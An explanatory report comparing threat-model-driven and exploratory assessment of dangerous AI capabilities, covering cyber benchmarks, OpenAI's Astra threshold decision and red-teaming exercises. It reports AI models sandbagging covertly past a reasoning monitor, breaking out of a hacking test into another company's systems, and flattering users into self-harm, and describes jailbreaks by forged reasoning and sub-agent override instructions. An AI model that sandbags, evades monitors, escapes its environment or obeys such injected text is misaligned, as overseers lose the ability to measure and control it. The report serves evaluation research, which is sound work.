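# Threat-model-driven and exploratory assessment of dangerous AI capabilities

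## Two ways to look for dangerous abilities in an AI model

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests for whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers test their own models, and outside evaluators and government institutes test them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, release it with extra safeguards, hold it back, or pause the training of a stronger one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, points out that such assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

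Evaluators look for dangerous abilities in two ways. In *threat-model-driven assessment*, they start from a specific account of how a harm would occur and measure the abilities named in that account. In *open-ended exploration*, they probe the model without deciding in advance which harm, task or score to look for.

### The vocabulary

A *threat model* specifies who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model's abilities would matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from Meta, in which an AI model automates every step of taking over a large company's network for a purpose such as ransom, even though the company has installed every security patch and requires multi-factor logins.

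A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, whether or not the model tends to do it. One example is the ability to find and exploit a flaw in an unfamiliar program. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Musheno (2026) calls a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. Many impressive skills don't qualify. A model that writes fluent propaganda, for example, changes little if the propagandist's main difficulty is finding an audience.

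*Propensity* is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. A model might be able to deceive its user but almost never do so.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by giving it a command line, a debugger and twenty attempts where an ordinary user would type one question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how well, "in specific conditions", so the same model can show different capabilities under different test conditions. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks. Anyone who tested it without that prompting would have underestimated its ability on those tasks.

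A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that can complete Meta's network takeover unaided. Developers publish such promises in *safety frameworks*, policies that state which severe risks they test for and what they do about the results. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve of these frameworks and found that nine covered two to four areas of risk, typically from among cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

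*Red teaming* means people or models deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm. For example, a virologist might try to get laboratory advice from a chatbot that should refuse to give it. Evaluators use red teaming in both approaches, so the term alone is weak evidence of which one they followed. A *transcript* is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. It can show that the model passed a hacking exercise by finding the answer file by accident, which the score alone would not show.

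### What evaluators fix before testing begins

Before running the model, evaluators can decide which harm they are worried about, what task to set, how to score the result, and what they will do in response to a given score. They decide all four in threat-model-driven assessment, and few or none in open-ended exploration. The table uses invented numbers to compare a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws with an exercise in which testers get a week to find out what the model can do.

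| | Test on known software flaws | A week of free testing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A criminal with modest skills breaks into company servers | Nobody has named one |
| Task | Take control of 40 practice machines, each with a published flaw | Whatever the testers think of |
| Scoring rule | Share of machines the model controls within two hours | Testers note what strikes them and argue later about how serious it is |
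| Decision | Above 50%, the developer restricts access before release | The developer reads the findings and then makes up its mind |

An assessment can easily shift from one approach towards the other. Telling free testers to stick to cybersecurity partly specifies the harm they are looking for, and asking them to rate severity as low, medium or high gives them a rough scoring rule. Similarly, an evaluator who runs the fixed test on the 40 machines and then reads the transcripts for anything unusual is adding exploration to that test.

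Real exercises fall all along this range. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a virology exam near the fixed end, with 322 scenario-based questions written by PhD-level virologists on the practical know-how of laboratory work. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, OpenAI often gives red teamers open-ended instructions and freedom to explore when it wants to understand new risks, while its more structured campaigns can come with preset domains, threat models and a reporting format.

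The broadest evidence for a spectrum comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. They ranged from asking testers to find any harmful behaviour to naming a single risk, and from leaving harm undefined to setting out categories with criteria for each. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

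Feffer and colleagues then tested whether the wording of the instructions matters. They had one AI model write 22,500 attacks in total on five others, using 45 versions of the instructions. The versions varied in how precisely they named the harm: a broad domain (physical harm), a subdomain (loss of life), or one concrete request (instructions for making the poison ricin). The broadest and narrowest wordings both produced more successful attacks than the wording in between, and instructions that included a definition of harm produced fewer. This is some evidence that a half-specified exercise can be less effective than a broader or narrower one. However, even the broadest version named a domain, so the study didn't test fully open instructions. It also measured how often attacks worked, not how many different dangers they revealed. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit which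 harms an exercise can find, which is probably the more durable lesson. It applies to exploratory work too, because explorers also have assumptions about what to look for, even if nobody wrote them down as a threat model.

### How each method goes wrong

Threat-model-driven assessment is prone to missing dangers outside the scenario it tests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. A bank worried about cat burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope. The team may then test the locks thoroughly without learning whether a smooth talker could persuade a clerk to open the door. Similarly, if an AI assistant handles a company's email, testing whether outsiders can trick it into leaking data by hiding instructions in a message reveals little about whether it might wreck the company's systems while working for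 a well-meaning employee.

The error is hard to catch because the test itself can run without problems. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o after evaluations failed to detect how excessively it flattered and agreed with people. The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. That was a failure to detect a propensity, but a missed capability would look the same to evaluators. Every test they had planned would produce a result, but none of the results would concern that capability.

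Exploratory testing is prone to the opposite problem, turning up odd behaviors whose importance nobody can judge. Red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found that it would sometimes, without being asked, answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. Ahmad and colleagues count this as the discovery of a novel risk, but the discovery doesn't show how dangerous the behavior is. That depends on whether a fraudster can trigger it at will and whether it works better than the voice-cloning software already on sale. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red teaming in general because exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears and reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with an ordinary web search. Without that baseline, a reader cannot tell whether a danger is new.

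### The case for exploring, and the case for naming the danger first

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, made an early and influential argument for exploration in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. As developers increase a language model's size, data and computing power, its overall error falls along a smooth curve that they can plot in advance, but its individual abilities need not follow such a curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got it right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion got it right 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where the average for a season is much easier to forecast than any given day.

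They also described a different kind of surprise, in which a model already has an ability but nobody has asked it to use it. To show this, they gave Anthropic's language models records of defendants from a Florida county and asked them to predict who would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this task, and the researchers think no language model should do it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a specialised risk-scoring algorithm. The model had also picked up a racial bias. When the description mentioned race, its false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

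These two surprises call for different remedies. Researchers noticed the leap in addition because they had given the same test to models of every size, and repeating a fixed test would catch the next leap of that kind. The recidivism result supports exploration, since no test for that ability existed until somebody thought of one. But the researchers chose that task because they already knew it was contentious. The experiment is good evidence that a model can have unnoticed abilities, but weaker evidence that people will find them without a target in mind.

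Supporters of exploration argue that because a model accepts any input on any subject, its makers may be unaware of most of what it can do, and a list of dangers drawn up beforehand will cover only what its writers imagined. Ganguli and colleagues therefore asked for evaluations that search for new capabilities, alongside the fixed datasets that measure known ones. Ahmad and colleagues add that when a system is truly new, nobody has enough experience with it to say what an ideal benchmark would measure, so the best available method is to have people probe it. Casper and colleagues want rapid, exploratory, high-coverage testing before release, so that developers don't ship risks they are unaware of. Recent events have supported this argument, above all the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment and into another company's systems.

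The case for naming the danger first owes much to Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they observed that very few existing tests aimed at anything of the kind. So they drew up a list of nine capabilities to test for:

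- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-horizon planning
- building other AI systems
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it)
- self-proliferation (escaping its developer's control and running copies of itself)

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" separates whether a model has dangerous capabilities from whether it tends to use them harmfully. It offers the rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers never intended.

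Proponents of threat-model-driven assessment argue that danger depends on the model, the actor using it and the obstacles that actor faces, so a test that leaves out the actor and the obstacles cannot measure it. CSIS wants evaluators to state the harmful outcome, what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model weakens and which obstacles remain. In one biology study, non-experts with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. An evaluator who found this ability through exploratory testing would have good reason to be alarmed. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-step work. The trial used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones may well give a different result, but testing for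 that would still require someone to specify laboratory work as the bottleneck.

Limited time is another reason to test for specific dangers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. If there are only a few days for testing, supporters of threat-model-driven assessment would rather use them on the harms that would kill the most people.

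Shevlane and colleagues also wanted tests that range from easy to hard and, where possible, give numerical results, so that developers can see a model approaching a dangerous level of ability before it gets there. They called for a portfolio of tests covering as many plausible threat models as possible, but still listed "unknown threat models" as one of the method's limitations because a highly capable model could find creative strategies for achieving its goals.

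## How a test is built from a specified harm

Cyberattack is the clearest case because in 2026 OpenAI worked from a feared harm to a decision about a real model. It started with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm. OpenAI defines this as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### The harm, and what attackers lack

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, lists three catastrophic cyber scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions.

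Most people who might want to do these things lack a working *exploit*, meaning code that turns a flaw in a program into control over the machine running it. Automated tools regularly find flaws, but many only make a program crash. Getting from a crash to control requires understanding in detail how the program lays out its memory, and human specialists still find it hard after decades of research. The scarcest exploits use *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't patched. OpenAI considers attacks built on new zero-days among the most serious because they are rare and hard to predict.

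So the ability to test for is finding flaws and turning them into exploits without a skilled human.

### ExploitGym: a task and a score

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests the second half of that ability by giving a model a real flaw and checking whether it can write the exploit. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with access to models.

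The benchmark has 898 tasks, each based on a flaw that affected real software. 520 tasks involve ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 involve V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript), and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it doesn't get the patch, which would reveal the cause.

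The target machine holds a secret string that the model can read only by running unauthorized code, so submitting the string proves that the attack worked. An AI judge then reads the transcript to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. When two of the researchers checked 58 cases by hand, one judge model agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56.

In one successful attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started with a five-line script that crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced only a harmless error on the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out that an object of a particular shape would make the normal version read beyond the end of a piece of memory. It used that to learn where things were in memory, then to read any address it chose, and finally to make the program run the command that printed the secret.

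Each model had one two-hour attempt per task, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters switched off. The targets' standard defences were also off, including one that shuffles memory addresses so attackers can't predict them. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on.

| Model | Secret captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
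|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 11 | 4 | 0 |

By the official score, shown in the middle column, the best model in May 2026 solved about one task in six. GPT-5.4's attack on V8 was among those that failed once the defences were on. The models differed most on the kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

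### The thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

A score means little until someone decides what should follow from it. OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for cyberattack. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

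OpenAI requires security controls while a High model is being developed, safeguards against misuse before it is released, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it is used at large scale inside the company. As of April 2025, OpenAI hadn't decided what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but neither threshold is itself a benchmark score. The company can add slower work such as expert red teaming. An internal committee reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Much of this depends on judgement, including how many systems count as "many". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critic was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the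 cyber ones.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it reported that it could not rule out capability at the higher threshold, Critical, in Astra, a model it was still developing. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores.

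By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an updated ExploitGym with 869 tasks. It also did much better than Sol on a new internal set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and used two zero-days in the process.

The most direct evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not offer it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took 12 hours to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

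Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems, so Astra could have fallen short under a stricter reading of the threshold. OpenAI took the more cautious reading and decided that Astra qualified.

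Taken literally, the framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. It monitored all use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold. It was responding to both the Astra finding and the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

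OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, reserving its most advanced cyber functions for vetted users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access and 92% under the programme for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

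The safeguards were the weakest part of this process. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore took less than four weeks to work out which safeguards a Critical model needed and to judge that Astra had them. On 28 September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety documentation that it thinks should come before any major training run continues.

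### What a low score rules out

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about Astra in biology, based on low scores. The Critical threshold for biology covers models that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI thinks one bottleneck is designing new biological parts, which requires predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. So it gave Astra laboratory results for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and asked it to predict the results for the rest.

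Astra's best score was 0.40, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI had provisionally set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. Filling gaps in an existing dataset is easier than designing something new, so a model that is bad at filling gaps is unlikely to be good at design. Astra also fell short on three other tests, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

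The reasoning is sound only for routes to harm that depend on the ability OpenAI tested. Likewise, a model that solved none of ExploitGym's tasks would probably be little help in turning memory flaws into exploits, but it might still write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords.

A model's performance on one step of a route to harm can also be a poor guide to its performance on the others. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on three stages of chemical or biological misuse: what hazardous facts a model knew, how well it resisted persistent attempts to get round its safeguards, and how usable its answers were once it complied. Correlations between the stages ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted. With only twelve models those figures are rough, but a regulator who saw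 only the knowledge scores could easily misjudge which model was riskier.

### Where the method breaks

A test's task can be a poor measure of the ability it is meant to represent. ExploitGym supplies the flaw, so its official score doesn't measure whether a model can find one, and it leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. Its scoring rule also excludes some of the most worrying behaviour. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 secrets through a flaw other than the intended one. In some runs, models abandoned the intended flaw as unworkable and searched for another. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though it would be worse for a real target such as a bank than an ordinary success. Exploratory assessment avoids this problem because it doesn't commit to a task in advance, but assessors still have to judge whether what they find matters.

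Weak elicitation is more dangerous, because it can make a capable model look safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one common type of memory flaw. With better tools and instructions from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

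A short time limit can also hide what a model can do. When Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task instead of two, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Refusals can lower a score too. On OpenAI's 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but it scored 90% once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Exploration can also underestimate a model. A tester chatting to GPT-4 Turbo without Naptime's tools would probably have missed its hacking ability.

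A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. For this reason, OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used to identify High cyber capability. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a separate test of writing exploits for V8, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the benchmark's hardest task requires.

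A high score may also reflect memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI wrote its internal set of newer flaws to avoid this problem, but new tests can saturate quickly. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark that OpenAI was using for the first time in a system card. Open-ended exploration has the advantage of having no maximum score.

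Finally, a model may recognise that someone is testing it and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

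Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag, but not whether it tends to. Sandbagging only lowers scores, so it leaves some doubt about Astra's low biology scores but gives no reason to doubt that Astra is dangerous in cybersecurity. Sandbagging can also affect exploratory testing, since a model may recognise a strange conversation as a test.

### How much evaluations can establish

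Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that even well-designed evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. A model that fails to break into a server might have succeeded with better tools, more training or a cleverer prompt, and no known method can confirm that testers have brought out everything the model can do.

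They think misuse is the more manageable case, because evaluators only need to find what human attackers could find. If evaluators have better access to a model than any attacker, they could in principle show that it adds little risk. This no longer holds if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it, because attackers then have the same access as the evaluators.

A model acting on its own is harder to assess, because it might be better at using its abilities than humans are at eliciting them. Extra training can sometimes make a sandbagging model show what it can do, but evaluators need examples to train it on, and they have none for skills that humans lack. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations shouldn't be the main way of ensuring that AI is safe. Their earlier *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions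 behind their tests, and halt development if the developers can't.

OpenAI accepts part of this. In its framework, it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. It tests versions that rarely refuse, with the best available tools, to try to match what a capable attacker could achieve. It also acted on Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical capability, before concluding that the model met the threshold. A developer who follows that rule can take precautions without proof of danger, but still needs some reason to suspect it, and a model that sandbagged on every test might never provide one.

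But Barnett and Thiergart go too far in treating a failed test as weak evidence in general. The Naptime result shows only that one poorly equipped test is weak evidence. Failure is stronger evidence when it persists after skilled people give the model more time, better tools and extra training. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made almost no progress on ExploitGym after about the first 30 minutes of its six hours. Better tools might still have helped, but the result is some reason to think that lack of time wasn't what held it back.

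They also doubt that evaluators can rely on early warnings. Developers hope that weaker versions of a dangerous ability will appear first and give them time to prepare, but the stronger version might follow soon after or arrive at the same time. OpenAI did get an early warning, with High in February and possible Critical in August, but six months wasn't enough to get its Critical safeguards ready.

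Even excellent tests of known harms would miss harms nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for instance, that a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify biological threats that humans have missed. Someone exploring the model freely might find that ability, if they knew enough biology to recognize the danger.

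## How human testers explore a model without a script

Whether free exploration finds a danger depends greatly on who explores. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six early exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found two kinds of human team. Some organisers picked specialists in fields such as law, health care and national security. Others used crowds of event visitors or paid online workers.

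Specialists usually got more time. Two of the six exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release, while members of a crowd spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Most testers of both kinds used an API, which let them send prompts and receive answers but not see or change the model's inner workings. Some specialists also got versions without the usual safeguards.

Testers then get a brief. In their 2026 review of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues found that briefs for human testers typically open with an objective, may suggest topics or ways of attacking, and often list what they mustn't do.

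From there the work resembles debugging. A tester notices an odd answer, repeats the prompt to see whether it was a fluke, and changes one thing at a time to find the cause. A useful record includes the exact prompts, replies and settings so someone else can reproduce the result. The organisers then discard duplicate findings, rank the rest and decide how much to publish.

Three well-documented exercises handled these steps very differently. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, which Anthropic ran with crowdworkers. The second took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and its organisers released their figures as *Generative Red Team Challenge*. OpenAI held the third in August 2025 on gpt-oss-20b, a model whose parameters anyone can download, under rules set out in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley,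 Marks and Howard, 2025).

| | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | gpt-oss-20b, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 324 US crowdworkers | 2,244 visitors | More than 5,900 participants |
| Brief | Make the assistant say harmful things | Complete any of 21 set challenges | Find flaws nobody has reported |
| Access | Chat | Chat | Chat and the model's parameters, but no retraining |
| Time | Half an hour or less for five conversations, as often as they liked | 50 minutes | Three weeks |
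| Output | 38,961 attacks | 17,469 conversations, with 2,702 accepted successes | More than 600 submissions, each with up to five findings |
| Who judged success | The attacker, with reviewers checking a sample | Graders | A panel of seven AI researchers |

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. The assistant then gave two replies at every turn, which doubled the chances of catching bad behaviour, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

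In an earlier test with a fixed set of standard prompts, Anthropic had found that showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made its output less toxic. But when people actively tried to provoke the model, it did no better than one without the examples. Anthropic would have overrated this safeguard if it had relied on the standard prompts alone. Models trained on human feedback did become harder to attack as they grew larger.

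The crowd's 38,961 attacks were less varied than the total suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term that started with a given letter and described a given group. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's own staff found in informal testing that they could get harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the published data contained no attacks of that kind.

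Anthropic also encouraged workers to stick to topics they could tolerate. This was a sensible protection, but it may partly explain why child abuse and self-harm were among the rarer subjects.

People often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 sampled conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.32 for the five-point ratings, including the attacker's own. Reducing the ratings to success or failure and leaving out the attacker's raised it to 0.55.

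A bigger problem for assessing dangerous capabilities was that Anthropic didn't know whether the workers could tell a working recipe from a useless one when they asked a model for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine. The exercise is much better evidence of how easily people could make the models misbehave than of what the models could help someone do.

### The DEF CON event of 2023

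Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House that the DEF CON event had shown how outsiders could find new risks. Yet the organisers had set all 21 challenges beforehand and tied each one to the White House's existing Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In one challenge, participants had to extract a hidden credit card number, and in another they had to make a model insist that an invented place was real. None mentioned weapons or malware. The event was therefore less exploratory than its publicity suggested, although a task such as making a model get its sums wrong is far too limited to count as a threat model.

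Participants could choose their challenges, and they held 2,350 conversations about the credit card but only 191 about whether a model treats majority and minority groups inconsistently. A tester can check a card number at once but needs at least two comparable answers to show inconsistent treatment. Participants had 50 minutes and a prize for the most points, so it made sense to choose the credit card challenge. Feffer and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2024 case studies, where crowds with little time kept returning to whatever was easy to break.

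Later analysis of the conversations produced a more surprising result. According to the organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), ordinary users can accidentally steer a model into error by mentioning their preferences or sounding sure of themselves. The model then gives them the answer they seem to want. The organisers had not set a challenge to look for this. OpenAI's evaluations still missed a related tendency in GPT-4o the following year, so developers don't necessarily test for a problem after findings about it are published.

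### The gpt-oss-20b challenge

OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000 for finding flaws in a model. It suggested nine topics, including deception, sabotage and sandbagging, but set no specific task. For each finding, entrants supplied prompts, outputs and a way to reproduce the result. Each team also explained how it had searched and what threat the flaws posed. Entrants therefore described the threat after finding the flaw, whereas threat-model-driven assessment starts with the threat.

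The judges, three of them from OpenAI, scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. A finding that duplicated a known flaw scored 0 for novelty. Only severity and breadth measure danger, so a mild but ingenious finding could outrank a serious one of a familiar kind.

One example of following a lead is a competition entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., which attacked the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b writes before it answers. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by an entrant who blogs as ndurner, describes the attack. They added forged reasoning about an invented policy to the user's prompt, for instance that a user with a lucky coin may receive restricted information, and the model followed the invented policy.

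To find out why the attack worked, Ye and Jasmine C. trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to identify which role in the conversation a piece of text belonged to. It classified the forged passage as the model's own reasoning. The attack worked on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, as well as on gpt-oss-20b. According to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a team that placed in the top 20 also attacked safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning.

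One of the ten winning entries, by the company Holistic AI (2025) and University College London, found weaknesses that appeared only when the model worked as an agent with tools and memory. In one test, the main agent handed a task to a sub-agent, and the attacker inserted an instruction to ignore the safety rules. The sub-agent complied about two-thirds of the time, but the same attack never worked on the model by itself. Holistic AI also reported that malicious text could persist in an agent's memory and resurface later. These results come from the company's own press release, but they point to a gap in chat-only testing. ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an entry that earned an honourable mention, documented inconsistent behaviour when the model seemed to recognise an evaluation.

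These findings all concern ways round the safeguards or bad behaviour by the model. They don't show how much harm someone could do with gpt-oss-20b, and the ban on retraining would have made that hard to establish. A criminal who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove refusals or add skills. OpenAI examined that risk separately by fine-tuning the larger gpt-oss-120b as an adversary might. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card reports that in most biology evaluations, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well without such fine-tuning. So OpenAI used threat-model-driven tests to decide whether the release added biological risk, and left the crowd to look for unexpected problems in a model it had already published.

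### Time and access in 2025 and 2026

Few outside testers get conditions as good as those of the gpt-oss challenge. It lasted three weeks, longer than the two-week upper end of the range that Feffer and colleagues found in 2026. OpenAI could also give testers the model's parameters at no extra risk, because it was releasing them to everyone. With a closed model, the developer decides what outsiders may see, which explains the limited access that Charnock and colleagues reported.

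It is often hard to tell how freely outside testers could explore. Some organisations publish their full instructions to testers, and others withhold them to prevent misuse. Feffer and colleagues also found reports that mention red teaming without describing the instructions. If a system card mentions only that outside experts red-teamed the model, readers can't tell whether the testers followed their own hunches or worked through the developer's list. Readers would need to know at least how many hours the testers spent, what they were asked to do, and whether they could turn off the safeguards.

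Company red teams often combine improvisation with structure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how testers at Microsoft use a common scheme for describing threats to guide their operations, then imitate real attacks on whole products. A product may include search, stored files and the ability to send email, and an attacker can exploit any of them. This approach lets testers improvise attacks while keeping them tied to a plausible route to harm.

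### Bug bounties with and without a named target

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer of money to outsiders who report a flaw and can demonstrate it. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes. AI bounties vary in whether the sponsor says what to look for.

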